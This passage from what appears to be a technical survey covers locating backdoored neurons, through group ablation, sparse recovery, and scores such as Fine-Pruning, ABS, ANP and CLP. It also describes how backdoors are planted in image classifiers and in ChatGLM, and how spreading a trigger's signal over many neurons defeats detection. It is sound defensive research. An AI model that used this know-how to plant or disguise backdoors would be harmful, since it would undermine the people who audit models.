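So far the searcher has chosen all the groups in advance. The alternative is to ablate the whole layer, then each half, then the halves of any half whose ablation had an effect, and so on. At each level, at most seven blocks contain planted neurons. If noise is negligible and the neurons' effects are additive, the search finds all seven neurons in 14 levels and at most 169 runs. Testing only one half of each block and getting the other half's effect by subtraction reduces the maximum to 85 runs. The calculation at each step is trivial.

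Krishnamurthy, Sharpnack and Singh (2018), in *Recovering Graph-Structured Activations using Adaptive Compressive Measurements*, analysed a noisy version of this procedure. This version drops a block if its total effect is close to zero, lists the whole block if the total is as high as it would be with every unit active, and otherwise splits it.

Distilled sensing was among the first adaptive methods. It measures units singly and uses its later measurements on those that still look promising. Suppose the effect of a planted neuron again equals the noise in one run. Ten runs for every neuron, 120,000 in all, shift a planted neuron's average by 3.2 standard deviations, and the best threshold then finds 1.5 of the seven planted neurons on average. Distilled sensing might start with four runs per neuron and drop every neuron with a negative average, which removes half of the ordinary neurons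 but only 2% of the planted ones. The remaining neurons get five runs each in the second round, six in the third, and so on. Ten rounds also take about 120,000 runs, and they leave about 12 ordinary neurons and 6.6 of the seven planted ones. A few dozen more runs on each remaining neuron separate the two groups.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues compare adaptive and non-adaptive methods under a fixed budget, defined as the sum of the squared weights in all the measurements. Ignoring constant factors, the smallest effect a searcher can find is proportional to √(ln *n*) when the measurements are chosen in advance and to √(ln *k*) when they are chosen adaptively, which gives 3.1 and 1.4 in the running example. Without further information about where the planted units are, no adaptive method can get below about 1 on this scale. If the planted units form one tight cluster in a known graph, such as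 a map of which neurons feed which, the figure can fall to about 0.3, because the searcher can measure the cluster as a block.

This budget is a little misleading for networks. Ablating 6,000 neurons uses 6,000 times as much of it as ablating one, although either takes a single run. The budget also leaves out the real drawback of ablating large groups, which is the damage to the network.

### When the effects do not add up

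The two solvers and the halving search all assume that a neuron has the same effect regardless of which others are off. Shilov and colleagues tested this on six neurons, each in a different layer, that make Llama 3.1 8B follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They ablated every other feed-forward neuron in those layers except the "always on" ones, then ablated the six in every possible combination. They measured the damage as the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero when the two match.

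| Neurons removed from the group of six | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any single one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The two that matter most together | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Ablating these neurons one at a time would make each of them look unimportant. Even the strongest, which can perform most of the group's function alone, would be overlooked because the others compensate when it is removed. Some groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

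Random groups can reveal backup units only if they are large enough to remove several backups in the same run. Other kinds of dependence require small groups. The next table shows a linear method's estimate of one neuron's average effect, where 1 means that the behaviour stops completely.

| How the behaviour depends on the neurons | Groups of 1% of the layer | Groups of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Two backups, either of which is enough | 0.01 | 0.5 |
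| Six backups, any of which is enough | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| Seven neurons that act only together | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Two neurons that balance each other, so that removing one has an effect but removing both has none | 0.98 | 0 |

The third row comes out this way because a random half of the layer almost always contains at least one of the seven planted neurons. The behaviour therefore stops in 99% of runs, which leaves little variation to explain. A searcher who doesn't know how the planted neurons interact should use groups of several sizes.

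Halving handles backup units worse than ablating random groups does. If two backups fall into different halves, ablating either half leaves the behaviour unchanged, and the search stops. Ablating everything except one half and checking whether the behaviour survives partly solves this problem. Shilov and colleagues count a group only if removing it disrupts the prediction and keeping it while removing the rest of the tested layers preserves the prediction.

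Another option is to give every pair of neurons its own column in *A*. There are 72 million pairs, but the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of columns. For seven active pairs, the lasso's formula gives about 260 runs, less than twice the earlier number. However, computing time soon becomes prohibitive for larger sets. Sets of six neurons would need about 4 × 10²¹ columns.

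### A guarantee for sparse networks

Sparse regression gives exact answers for one kind of nonlinear network, which has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, a single number as output, and mostly zero weights. In *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025) recover such a network's weights from examples of its inputs and outputs, without ablating anything.

A ReLU neuron is linear on the inputs that switch it on and zero on the rest, so the network's output is linear in the weights once we fix which examples switch each neuron on. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci build a matrix with one block of columns for every possible on-off pattern over the examples. The network's weights then become a very long list with few nonzero entries, which iterative hard thresholding finds. The algorithm must keep more entries than the true number of nonzero weights because the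 columns of this matrix are more alike than those of a purely random one.

They proved that this recovers the weights exactly with high probability if the inputs are normally distributed and the weights meet certain restrictions. Each neuron must be on for at least a fixed share of the examples, and any two neurons' on-off patterns must differ on at least a fixed share. The number of examples needed grows with the number of nonzero weights rather than the total number of weights.

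The guarantee doesn't cover noise, deeper networks or several outputs, although experiments with three layers and with several outputs succeeded. It also assumes that the whole network is sparse, whereas a backdoored network has a few planted neurons among thousands of active ordinary ones. A neuron that fires only on a trigger also fails the first condition, because it is off for nearly every random input.

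### Do behaviours rest on few units?

Group ablation saves runs only if *k*, the number of neurons a behaviour depends on, is small. By the lasso's formula, random groups take more runs than single ablations once *k* exceeds about 600 of the 12,000 neurons.

If superposition is common, many behaviours will exceed that limit, because each concept involves many neurons. A backdoor might then consist of slight changes to a thousand neurons, but in a sparse autoencoder the same backdoor might be a single feature. Finding one planted feature among 500,000 would take only about 28 group ablations.

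Early studies of neurons in language models supported this view. Cammarata describes two of them in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay that argues against the view. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in an OpenAI project from the same year, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most lenient measure. For the image classifier AlexNet, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components, which are directions across many neurons, gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons.

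Neurons can respond to unrelated things without superposition. The concepts may lie along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Ablating neurons would then be just as inefficient as it is under superposition.

Several studies from 2026 reach more favorable conclusions about neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders wrongly used the coordinates of a feed-forward block's output, where the output weights have already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made the smallest adequate set about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

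One study tested subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". It kept the highest-scoring neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and set all the others to their average activations. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each position in the text, were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. The model has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, so the fraction involved in agreement is easily small enough for group ablation.

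Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing of concepts to neurons that first detect one concept and then expand to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on how one decides whether a neuron has one job or two.

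The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the activations in each token's chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

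Within weeks, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied by comparing how many neurons 23 open models needed when each was allowed a 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how tokens were sorted among the experts.

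These numbers are compatible with those of Arora and colleagues. Predicting a token uses many abilities at once, which together may need 286,000 neurons even if each needs only 200. The number of neurons per behaviour matters more for locating a backdoor, and it varies widely.

Shilov and colleagues, several of whom also work at Goodfire, tried to find out how common such sparse behaviours are. They recorded the most influential neurons on ten million prompts, linked neurons that repeatedly appeared together, and split the resulting graph into groups of up to 128. On 10.3% of new prompts, at least one group passed their two tests for at least one layer, compared with about 3% when group members were shuffled. Most of the successful groups handled things such as set phrases, the suppression of particular words, and formatting. Shilov and colleagues note that the method may have missed sparse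 behaviours in the other 90% of prompts, but the result does not show that language models are sparse in general. The method would also be unlikely to find a backdoor on its own, since neurons that fire only on a secret trigger would never appear together on ordinary prompts.

Factual knowledge seems to be more spread out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons. Those neurons had understandable roles, which helps a person reading the network but does little for a search that needs *k* to be small. They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire, and in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron fires for both a password-cracking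 program and the Gospel of John, but adds "John" in both cases. In *Part 2*, they report that the output vectors of single neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, so one neuron can be enough to cause a behaviour even where removing one would not stop it.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which has to carry far more concepts than it has coordinates, but not among feed-forward neurons, where overlapping concepts would interfere and cause too much noise. If that is right, a searcher should ablate neurons inside the feed-forward blocks and features in the residual stream.

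Using features as the units also has a drawback. Arora and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly. No feature represents the part it misses, so a backdoor that runs through that part would remain even if every feature were ablated.

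## Backdoored image classifiers: scoring neurons and checking the answer

Someone who receives an image classifier from an outside firm usually has the network and a few hundred clean images, but not the trigger, so group ablation won't work. Between 2018 and 2022, security researchers proposed several other ways to score neurons, most of which don't require the trigger. Each relies on an assumption about how planted neurons differ from ordinary ones. The researchers worked mostly with convolutional networks, so a "neuron" in this section is usually a whole channel.

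### Low activation on clean images

The oldest of these scores is a neuron's average activation on clean inputs, where a low average is suspicious. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, took the idea from BadNets, where some neurons fired only when the trigger was present. For *N* clean images, the score of neuron *j* is

*s*ⱼ = (*a*ⱼ(*x*₁) + … + *a*ⱼ(*x*_N)) / *N*

The defence works in three steps:

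1. Run the clean images through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average. Researchers call this pruning, and its effect is the same as permanently ablating the neuron to zero.
3. Measure accuracy on clean images, and keep removing neurons until accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen amount (4% in the experiments).

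Liu and colleagues noticed that pruning went through three phases. The first neurons pruned responded to neither clean nor triggered images, so nothing changed. The next responded only to the trigger, and the attack stopped working. After that, pruning removed neurons that the network needed for clean images.

They tested the method on three backdoors. In a face recogniser, a particular pair of sunglasses made the network identify any wearer as one chosen person, and pruning reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0%. In a speech recogniser, added noise made the network identify each spoken digit as the next one, and pruning reduced the rate from 77% to 13%. For the Post-it note attack on traffic signs, pruning reduced it from 98% to 35%.

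This method locates backdoored neurons poorly, because the attack success rate fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned. A list of the pruned neurons would therefore contain most of the layer. Those pruned in the first phase were ordinary neurons with more suspicious scores than the planted ones. Liu and colleagues recommended briefly retraining the pruned network on clean images, which in one case reduced attack success to 0% and lowered accuracy by 0.4%. Retraining also changes the remaining neurons, which makes it even harder to tell which ones carried the backdoor.

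### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Instead of waiting for a neuron to fire, a searcher can force it to. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS* (short for "artificial brain stimulation"), set one neuron's activation to a range of values and recorded how the network's outputs changed. A neuron is suspicious if stimulating it strongly raises the output for one particular label, whatever the image shows. Writing *z*ₜ(*x*) for the output for label *t* on image *x*, and *z*ₜ(*x*; *a*ⱼ = *v*) for the same output with neuron *j* held at *v*, a simple version of the score is

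*s*ⱼ = max over *t* and *v* of the smallest value, over all images *x*, of *z*ₜ(*x*; *a*ⱼ = *v*) − *z*ₜ(*x*)

Ordinary neurons can also score high. For example, a neuron that detects whiskers should raise the output for "cat". The method therefore has a second stage, which uses the stimulation results to search for an input pattern that acts as a trigger. Finding one confirms that the neuron is compromised. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a thesis that covers this method, adds a comparison of features to tell complex triggers apart from natural ones.

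ABS needs only one image per label. It detected more than 90% of backdoored networks in most tests and did better than Neural Cleanse, which required more images and worked well only for small triggers. The detection rate counts networks, so it doesn't measure how accurately ABS locates backdoored neurons.

The method assumes that stimulating one neuron is enough to produce the attacker's output. It can find backup neurons that single ablations miss, because each of them can raise the output alone. It misses neurons that act only together, because stimulating one of them has no effect.

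### Sensitivity to small changes in the weights

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for neurons that cause misclassifications when their weights and biases are perturbed. They multiplied each neuron's input weights by 1 + δⱼ and its bias by 1 + ξⱼ, choosing all the δⱼ and ξⱼ together, within −ε to ε, to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. For the same ε, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one, and most of those errors were predictions of the attacker's label, even though no image contained the trigger. They attribute this to backdoor neurons that are nearly inactive on clean images but can fire when a weight or bias increases slightly.

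To convert this into a score for each neuron, their method, ANP, multiplies the neuron's weights by a mask *m*ⱼ between 0 and 1. All masks start at 1, and the method then looks for the masks that minimise

α *L*(*m*) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of *L*(*m* + δ, ξ)

where *L* is the network's loss on clean images. The first term keeps the network accurate. The second lowers the masks of neurons that a harmful change in the weights would exploit. The algorithm alternates between two steps, 2,000 times in the main experiments:

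1. Start from a random change to the weights and biases, then move it one step in the direction that increases the loss most.
2. Adjust the masks to reduce the combined loss.

Finally, it prunes every neuron with a mask below 0.2. Wu and Wang used ε = 0.4 and α = 0.2, with 500 clean images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They tested six attacks on ResNet-18, which has 4,810 neurons by their count. Average attack success fell from 97.6% to 1.2%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points.

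In side experiments, ANP with one harmful step per round pruned 233 neurons from a network whose trigger was a faint overlay, and attack success fell to 0.5%. With ten steps per round it pruned 296, but attack success was still 31%. The larger set probably missed some important neurons that the smaller one included. Wu and Wang suggest that a stronger perturbation makes so many ordinary neurons sensitive that the backdoor neurons no longer stand out.

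The other experiment used a small classifier of handwritten digits. Pruning two neurons in its second convolutional layer reduced attack success to 0.4%, with clean accuracy at 99.0%. Pruning 150 neurons in the fully connected layer reduced attack success to 4.4% and clean accuracy to 92.5%.

### Large weights

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, used no images at all. They reasoned that a small trigger has to cause a large change in the output, so some channels must react strongly to small changes in the picture. The Lipschitz constant of a function measures this. It is the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. For channel *k* in layer *l*, it is at most

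‖*w*ₖ‖ × σ(*W*₁) × σ(*W*₂) × … × σ(*W*ₗ₋₁)

Here *w*ₖ stands for the channel's own weights, and σ(*W*) is the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch any vector. All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so only ‖*w*ₖ‖ matters when ranking them. For a convolutional channel, Zheng and colleagues rearrange the filter into a matrix and use its σ instead. Their method, CLP, prunes a channel if its score is more than *u* standard deviations above the layer's average, with *u* set to 3 for CIFAR-10.

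A toy layer of 12 neurons illustrates the rule. Each neuron has two input weights, so its score is √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²). Eleven neurons are ordinary, with three scores of 0.9, five of 1.0 and three of 1.1. The twelfth is planted and has weights 3 and 4, for a score of 5. The mean of the 12 scores is 1.33 and the standard deviation is 1.11. The threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, or 1.33 + 3 × 1.11 = 4.66, so the rule prunes only the planted neuron.

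If a second planted neuron with a score of 5 replaces one of the ordinary neurons with a score of 1.0, the mean rises to 1.67 and the standard deviation to 1.49, which puts the threshold at 6.14. The rule finds neither planted neuron. Making their weights ten times as large doesn't help, because their scores rise to 50 but the threshold rises to 64.

The planted neurons raise the standard deviation that the rule compares them with. By Cantelli's inequality, no more than 1/(1 + *u*²) of any set of numbers can lie *u* or more standard deviations above the mean. With *u* = 3 this is 10%, so the rule can't prune more than a tenth of a layer, and it can't prune anything in a layer of ten neurons or fewer. A threshold based on the median would avoid the problem. In the toy layer with two planted neurons, the median is 1.0 and the median distance from it is 0.1. If that distance is scaled in the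 usual way to estimate the standard deviation of a normal distribution, a threshold three standard deviations above the median is 1.44, and both planted neurons are well above it.

Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CLP reduced average attack success from 98.7% to 2.8% and accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. It took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. The best value of *u* varied by architecture. It was about 9 for VGG-16, which did not work for the others, though values between 3 and 4 were generally acceptable. With *u* close to zero, CLP prunes nearly everything, and attack success sometimes returned to 100%, presumably because the ruined network gave every image the attacker's label.

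Zheng and colleagues also partly checked whether the method had located the backdoor. They measured how much the trigger, which a defender wouldn't have, changed each channel of one backdoored network. Most of the channels with extreme changes also had unusually high scores, which supports the method's main assumption, at least for that network.

### Two groups of pre-activations

A neuron's pre-activation is its weighted sum before the nonlinear function. Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, a second paper from 2022, observed that an ordinary neuron's pre-activations are roughly normal and hardly change when the trigger appears. For a planted neuron, clean and triggered images form two groups with different averages. If a share ρ of the images contain the trigger, the pre-activations follow the mixture

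(1 − ρ) × Normal(μ, σ²) + ρ × Normal(μ̂, σ̂²)

Someone who has the poisoned training data can look for this mixture without knowing which images are poisoned. They rescale each neuron's pre-activations to a variance of 1 and compute their entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance, so an unusually low value suggests two groups.

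A searcher with only clean images can use batch normalisation, a step that many image networks apply after each convolution. During training, it rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch of images, and it keeps running averages of both for later use. If the training data was poisoned, these stored averages include the triggered images. Call the stored mean and variance μ̃ and σ̃². The score is the KL divergence between the normal distribution with the clean images' mean and variance and the one with the stored values:

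ln(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²) / (2σ̃²) − 1/2

Suppose 10% of the training images were poisoned and the trigger moves a planted neuron's pre-activation by 4 standard deviations. On a scale where clean images have mean 0 and variance 1, the stored mean is then 0.4, the stored variance is 2.44, and the score is 0.18. If the trigger moves the pre-activation by 1 standard deviation, the score is about 0.006. A backdoor that shifted four neurons by 1 standard deviation each, instead of one neuron by 4, would give each of them a score about 29 times lower.

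This method gets around the main limitation of clean data because the stored averages still reflect the triggered images from training. It works only if the network stores such averages and they were computed on poisoned data. Most language models use normalisation that stores no averages.

On CIFAR-10, the entropy score reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.3% to 2.5%, and the batch normalisation score reduced it to 3.2%. The batch normalisation score took 0.4 seconds, and ten clean images were enough for three of the attacks. Both methods set their thresholds at three standard deviations from the layer's mean, so the 10% limit applies to them too.

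### What attack success leaves open

Apart from ABS, the main evidence for these methods is that the attack success rate falls after pruning. This is evidence that the pruned neurons influence the backdoor, which may be enough for a defender who wants a usable network. But it doesn't show that they were the planted ones. A backdoor that passes through ten layers can stop working when one layer is damaged, and a long enough list of pruned neurons is likely to include some that the backdoor depends on.

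The results also depend on the choice of attacks and settings. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) found that the defences of the time were often sensitive to settings, made restrictive assumptions about the backdoor, and performed poorly against attackers who adapt. ANP, published a year later, nearly eliminated all six attacks in Wu and Wang's experiments, but it left attack success at 86% when Zheng and colleagues tested it against a version of BadNets that changes every label to the next one. In general, attackers can spread or disguise the signal that a given score relies on.

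### Networks with a known answer

To find out whether these methods name the right neurons, someone has to plant backdoors in neurons chosen beforehand. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BDefects4NN*, did this for 1,654 networks. They used four architectures (VGG-13, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34) and three sets of images: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with 100 categories, and the traffic-sign collection GTSRB. They made each network as follows:

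1. Take a clean network and rank the neurons in each layer by how much they contribute to its output, estimated as activation times gradient.
2. Choose a group of neurons from every layer except the output layer. The groups came in four sizes, which were one or two neurons per layer, 5% of each layer, 10% and 20%. Successive groups worked down the ranking, so they covered both important and unimportant neurons.
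3. Plant a backdoor in the group with one of four attacks.
4. Ablate the group, and keep the network only if attack success falls by more than 50 percentage points.

Three of the attacks poison the training data. BadNets adds a patch to the image, Blended adds a faint overlay, and TrojanNN uses a trigger designed to excite particular neurons. For these, Xiao and colleagues retrained only the chosen neurons and the final classification layer. The fourth attack, SRA, trains a separate small network to recognise the trigger, replaces the chosen neurons with it, and cuts the small network's connections to the rest of the model.

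The backdoors had an average attack success rate of 99.3%. Ablating the planted group reduced attack success by an average of 88.8 percentage points and clean accuracy by 10.1, so the labels mostly identify the neurons that matter to the backdoor.

The database has some limitations. The 48 combinations of architecture, image set and attack, with 55 groups each, make 2,640 attempts, of which 37% failed the ablation test. Excluding the failures is reasonable because a label is meaningless if the labelled neurons don't carry the backdoor, but it also removes any backdoor that can work through other neurons, and those are the hardest to control. The retrained classification layer may also carry part of a backdoor, and no label covers it. The largest groups also made some networks noticeably inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 networks with 20% of their neurons planted had an average clean accuracy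 of 59%, compared with about 90% for clean networks across the four architectures, so a customer who checked the accuracy would have rejected them.

### How well the methods found the planted neurons

Xiao and colleagues tested six methods, each with access to 5% of the clean training data. Four came from backdoor research: low activation (from Fine-Pruning), Neural Cleanse, ANP and CLP. The Neural Cleanse method reconstructs a trigger and ranks neurons by how much their activations change when the trigger is added to clean images. The other two methods came from software engineering. Deepmufl makes many small changes to a network and uses their effect on test results to decide which parts are faulty. SLICER treats neurons as suspicious if they contribute little to the output on clean images. Xiao and colleagues did not test ABS or the pre-activation scores.

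Each method was given the number of neurons planted in each layer and selected that many. This made the test easier than a real search, where the number would be unknown. The low-activation score and Neural Cleanse were at a disadvantage because they selected neurons only in the penultimate layer.

The measure of success was a weighted Jaccard index:

score = *c* × (number of planted neurons) / (number of neurons that are planted, listed or both)

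where *c* is the share of the planted group's total contribution to the backdoor that comes from neurons on the list. Suppose ten neurons are planted and contribute equally, and a method names ten, of which eight are right. Then *c* is 0.8, twelve neurons are planted or listed, and the score is 0.8 × 10/12 = 67%. The index is stricter than precision, which would be 80%.

The table gives the average scores over the four architectures on CIFAR-10. For comparison, the last row gives the expected score from picking the right number of neurons at random in each layer. This score is about *f*/(2 − *f*) if a fraction *f* of the neurons in every layer is planted.

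| Method | 1–2 neurons per layer | 5% of each layer | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low activation, one layer only | 0.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Neural Cleanse, one layer only | 12.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Deepmufl | 4.4% | 3.2% | 7.7% | 13.6% |
| SLICER | 4.6% | 11.4% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| ANP | 34.3% | 39.1% | 36.7% | 34.2% |
| CLP | 81.8% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 18.8% |
| Random list | below 1% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.1% |

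The average score over all methods and sizes is 17.6%. CLP works very well when only one or two neurons per layer are planted. If those neurons contribute equally, a score of 81.8% means that about 90% of the neurons it lists are correct. At the largest size, only about 32% are correct, compared with 20% for guessing. About half of the neurons ANP lists are correct at every size.

The two methods restricted to one layer scored low partly because of that restriction. In VGG-16, which has 4,224 channels, the largest layers have 512 each. A perfect list for one of these layers would score only about 12% if all planted neurons contributed equally. Neural Cleanse scored 22% on VGG-16 with the smallest groups, so the planted neurons near the output must have contributed more than an equal share.

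CLP was also by far the fastest of the better methods, averaging 6 seconds per network, compared with 389 for ANP. Deepmufl took more than six hours. All the methods together did about 2.2 times as well on the VGG networks as on the ResNets, possibly because the ResNets' shortcut connections, which carry activations past some layers, make planted neurons stand out less.

### Why the size of the group matters

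CLP's decline is expected when more neurons share the same total effect. Suppose the planted neurons in a 512-channel layer must produce a fixed total effect on the next layer, and that this requires their scores to exceed those of ordinary neurons by a total of 20 standard deviations, divided equally among them. The last column gives √(2 ln(*n*/*k*)), the shift needed for almost full localisation in the model of independent normal noise.

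| Planted neurons in the layer | Shift of each | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 26 (5%) | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 102 (20%) | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Larger groups need only a slightly smaller shift, while the shift of each neuron falls in proportion to the size of the group. Training doesn't divide the shift this evenly among neurons, which is presumably why CLP still did better than guessing at the largest size on these architectures. The same argument applies to Neural Cleanse, because a trigger that acts through more neurons can change each of them less.

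The inflated standard deviation from the toy layer did not affect these results, because CLP was given the number of neurons to flag. With its usual threshold, CLP would have had the same problem and could have flagged at most half of a group that made up 20% of a layer, however large the weights were.

ANP probably holds up better because it changes all the neurons at once. A hundred planted neurons with small individual effects can do a lot of damage together, so the optimisation lowers their masks even though none stands out on its own.

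Deepmufl and SLICER score higher as the groups grow, but deepmufl's gain is mostly due to chance, since its score stays close to that of a random list from 5% upwards. SLICER does clearly better than chance at 5% and 10%, and its score depends heavily on how the backdoor was inserted. It looks for neurons that don't help with clean images, and SRA creates such neurons by cutting them off from the rest of the network. In ResNet-18 networks with one or two planted neurons per layer, SLICER found almost nothing under BadNets, but its score was about 30 percentage points higher under SRA. ANP's score, averaged over the four sizes, was 22 points lower under SRA, and no method was best for every attack.

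The order stayed roughly the same in further tests with other attacks and architectures, but CLP's scores could drop sharply as more neurons were planted. On VGG-13, Xiao and colleagues tried DFST, which has a stealthier trigger, and SIG, which leaves the labels of the poisoned images unchanged. CLP scored about 77% for both when one or two neurons per layer were planted. When 5% of each layer was planted, it scored 3.4% for DFST and 7.0% for SIG, compared with 2.6% for guessing. On MobileNetV2, it scored 7.2% for the largest groups, which is worse than guessing.

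### When the wrong list works better

Since the planted neurons are known, the database can also show how closely attack success tracks localisation. Xiao and colleagues pruned the neurons on each list and measured the result, including for a perfect list that contained exactly the planted neurons. These are the averages for some of the VGG-13 networks on CIFAR-10:

| Planted neurons | List | Localisation score | Fall in attack success, points | Fall in clean accuracy, points |
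|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 per layer | Neural Cleanse | 21% | 84.8 | 0.8 |
| 1–2 per layer | Perfect | 100% | 98.5 | 0.2 |
| 5% | CLP | 35% | 72.4 | 22.0 |
| 5% | ANP | 46% | 97.3 | 3.3 |
| 5% | Perfect | 100% | 86.5 | 12.2 |
| 20% | Perfect | 100% | 90.0 | 37.8 |

Neural Cleanse did well on attack success in the first row even though it missed most of the planted neurons, because pruning only had to cut the backdoor's path in one layer. When the researchers retrained the listed neurons on clean images instead of pruning them, attack success fell by only 1.6 points, because the planted neurons in the other layers still worked.

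The comparison at 5% is stronger evidence against using attack success as a measure. ANP's list was wrong about many of the planted neurons, yet pruning it removed more of the backdoor than pruning the true list and lowered accuracy on ordinary images less. This can happen because ANP chooses neurons partly to preserve clean accuracy, while the true list includes some neurons needed to classify ordinary images. A benchmark that measured only attack success and clean accuracy would have ranked ANP above a method that returned the true list.

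Accurate localisation matters even less when the neurons are retrained. With the backdoor planted in 10% of each layer's neurons, retraining the neurons on CLP's list reduced attack success by 92.1 points, averaged over the four architectures, while retraining the true backdoor neurons reduced it by 94.8. CLP's average localisation score at that backdoor size was 27.5%.

Methods that located the planted neurons more accurately also tended to remove more of the backdoor. With one or two planted neurons per layer, pruning the neurons CLP listed reduced attack success by an average of 94.9 points with almost no loss of accuracy. But the relationship is too loose for attack success to be used as a measure of localisation.

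Xiao and colleagues also planted a backdoor in ChatGLM, a language model with 6 billion weights, by retraining 10% of the neurons in each attention layer. A trigger word made the model classify any film review as negative. They could apply only the low-activation score, because the others did not carry over directly to transformers and text. It scored 0.3% on localisation, and pruning the neurons it flagged left attack success at 99.6%.

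### Scores based on paths and groups

More recent work has moved away from judging each neuron separately. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) uses Shapley values, a concept from game theory, to guide repairs. A neuron's Shapley value is the average effect of removing it, over every order in which one could remove all the neurons. If two neurons back each other up, each gets half the effect of removing both, so the score doesn't overlook them. There are too many possible orders to try them all, so the values have to be estimated from a sample.

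Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, traced routes from the input to the output. They studied a small network that classifies records of computer traffic as malicious or benign. It has 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. For any one record, the pattern of active ReLU neurons is fixed, so the output before the final nonlinear function is a sum of one term per input feature (plus a constant):

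contribution of feature *j* = β*ⱼ* × *x*ⱼ

The slope βⱼ is the gradient of that output with respect to the feature. An active path is a chain of weights that leads from an input feature to the output through neurons that are on. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the contributions of all features for every record that the network classifies as benign.
2. Reduce them to a few dimensions and group similar records into clusters.
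3. Compare each cluster's average contributions with those of the largest cluster, and inspect the features that differ most.
4. Find the active paths that the suspicious cluster uses often and the largest cluster doesn't, and set their first weights, those leading from the suspicious features to the first hidden layer, to zero.

The backdoor used a packet's time-to-live, a counter that limits how many routers it can pass through. In the original data, the highest value in each record was between 62 and 64. Høyheim and colleagues raised this value to 66 in 1% of the records and labelled the malicious ones among them as benign. The trained network detected 91.3% of malicious records without the trigger and 5.2% of those with it.

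Clustering separated 3,233 records, all with a value of 66, from a much larger group that contained only three such records. The time-to-live feature differed most between the two clusters. After the researchers removed the suspicious weights, the network recognised 90.9% of malicious records with or without the trigger, without retraining.

In a second experiment, the trigger combined two features, the highest and lowest time-to-live. The network missed every malicious record that contained the trigger, but recognised 90.5% of them after the repair. The two clusters were less distinct than in the first experiment, with about 12% of the triggered records ending up in the main cluster. Each of the two features also contributed less than the single feature had before. The signal was spread over input features, which is a milder form of the problem CLP had when the signal was spread over neurons.

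Unlike the earlier scores, this method identifies the trigger, so an analyst can judge whether the network has any good reason to rely on that feature. That judgement is necessary because the method can't distinguish a backdoor from overfitting or an innocent correlation. The method also needs data that contains the trigger, and Høyheim and colleagues tested it only on backdoors they had planted themselves in one synthetic dataset. The test was also easy, because no record in the original data had a maximum time-to-live of 66. Counting the values in the poisoned data would have revealed something odd without looking inside the network.

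## Language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models

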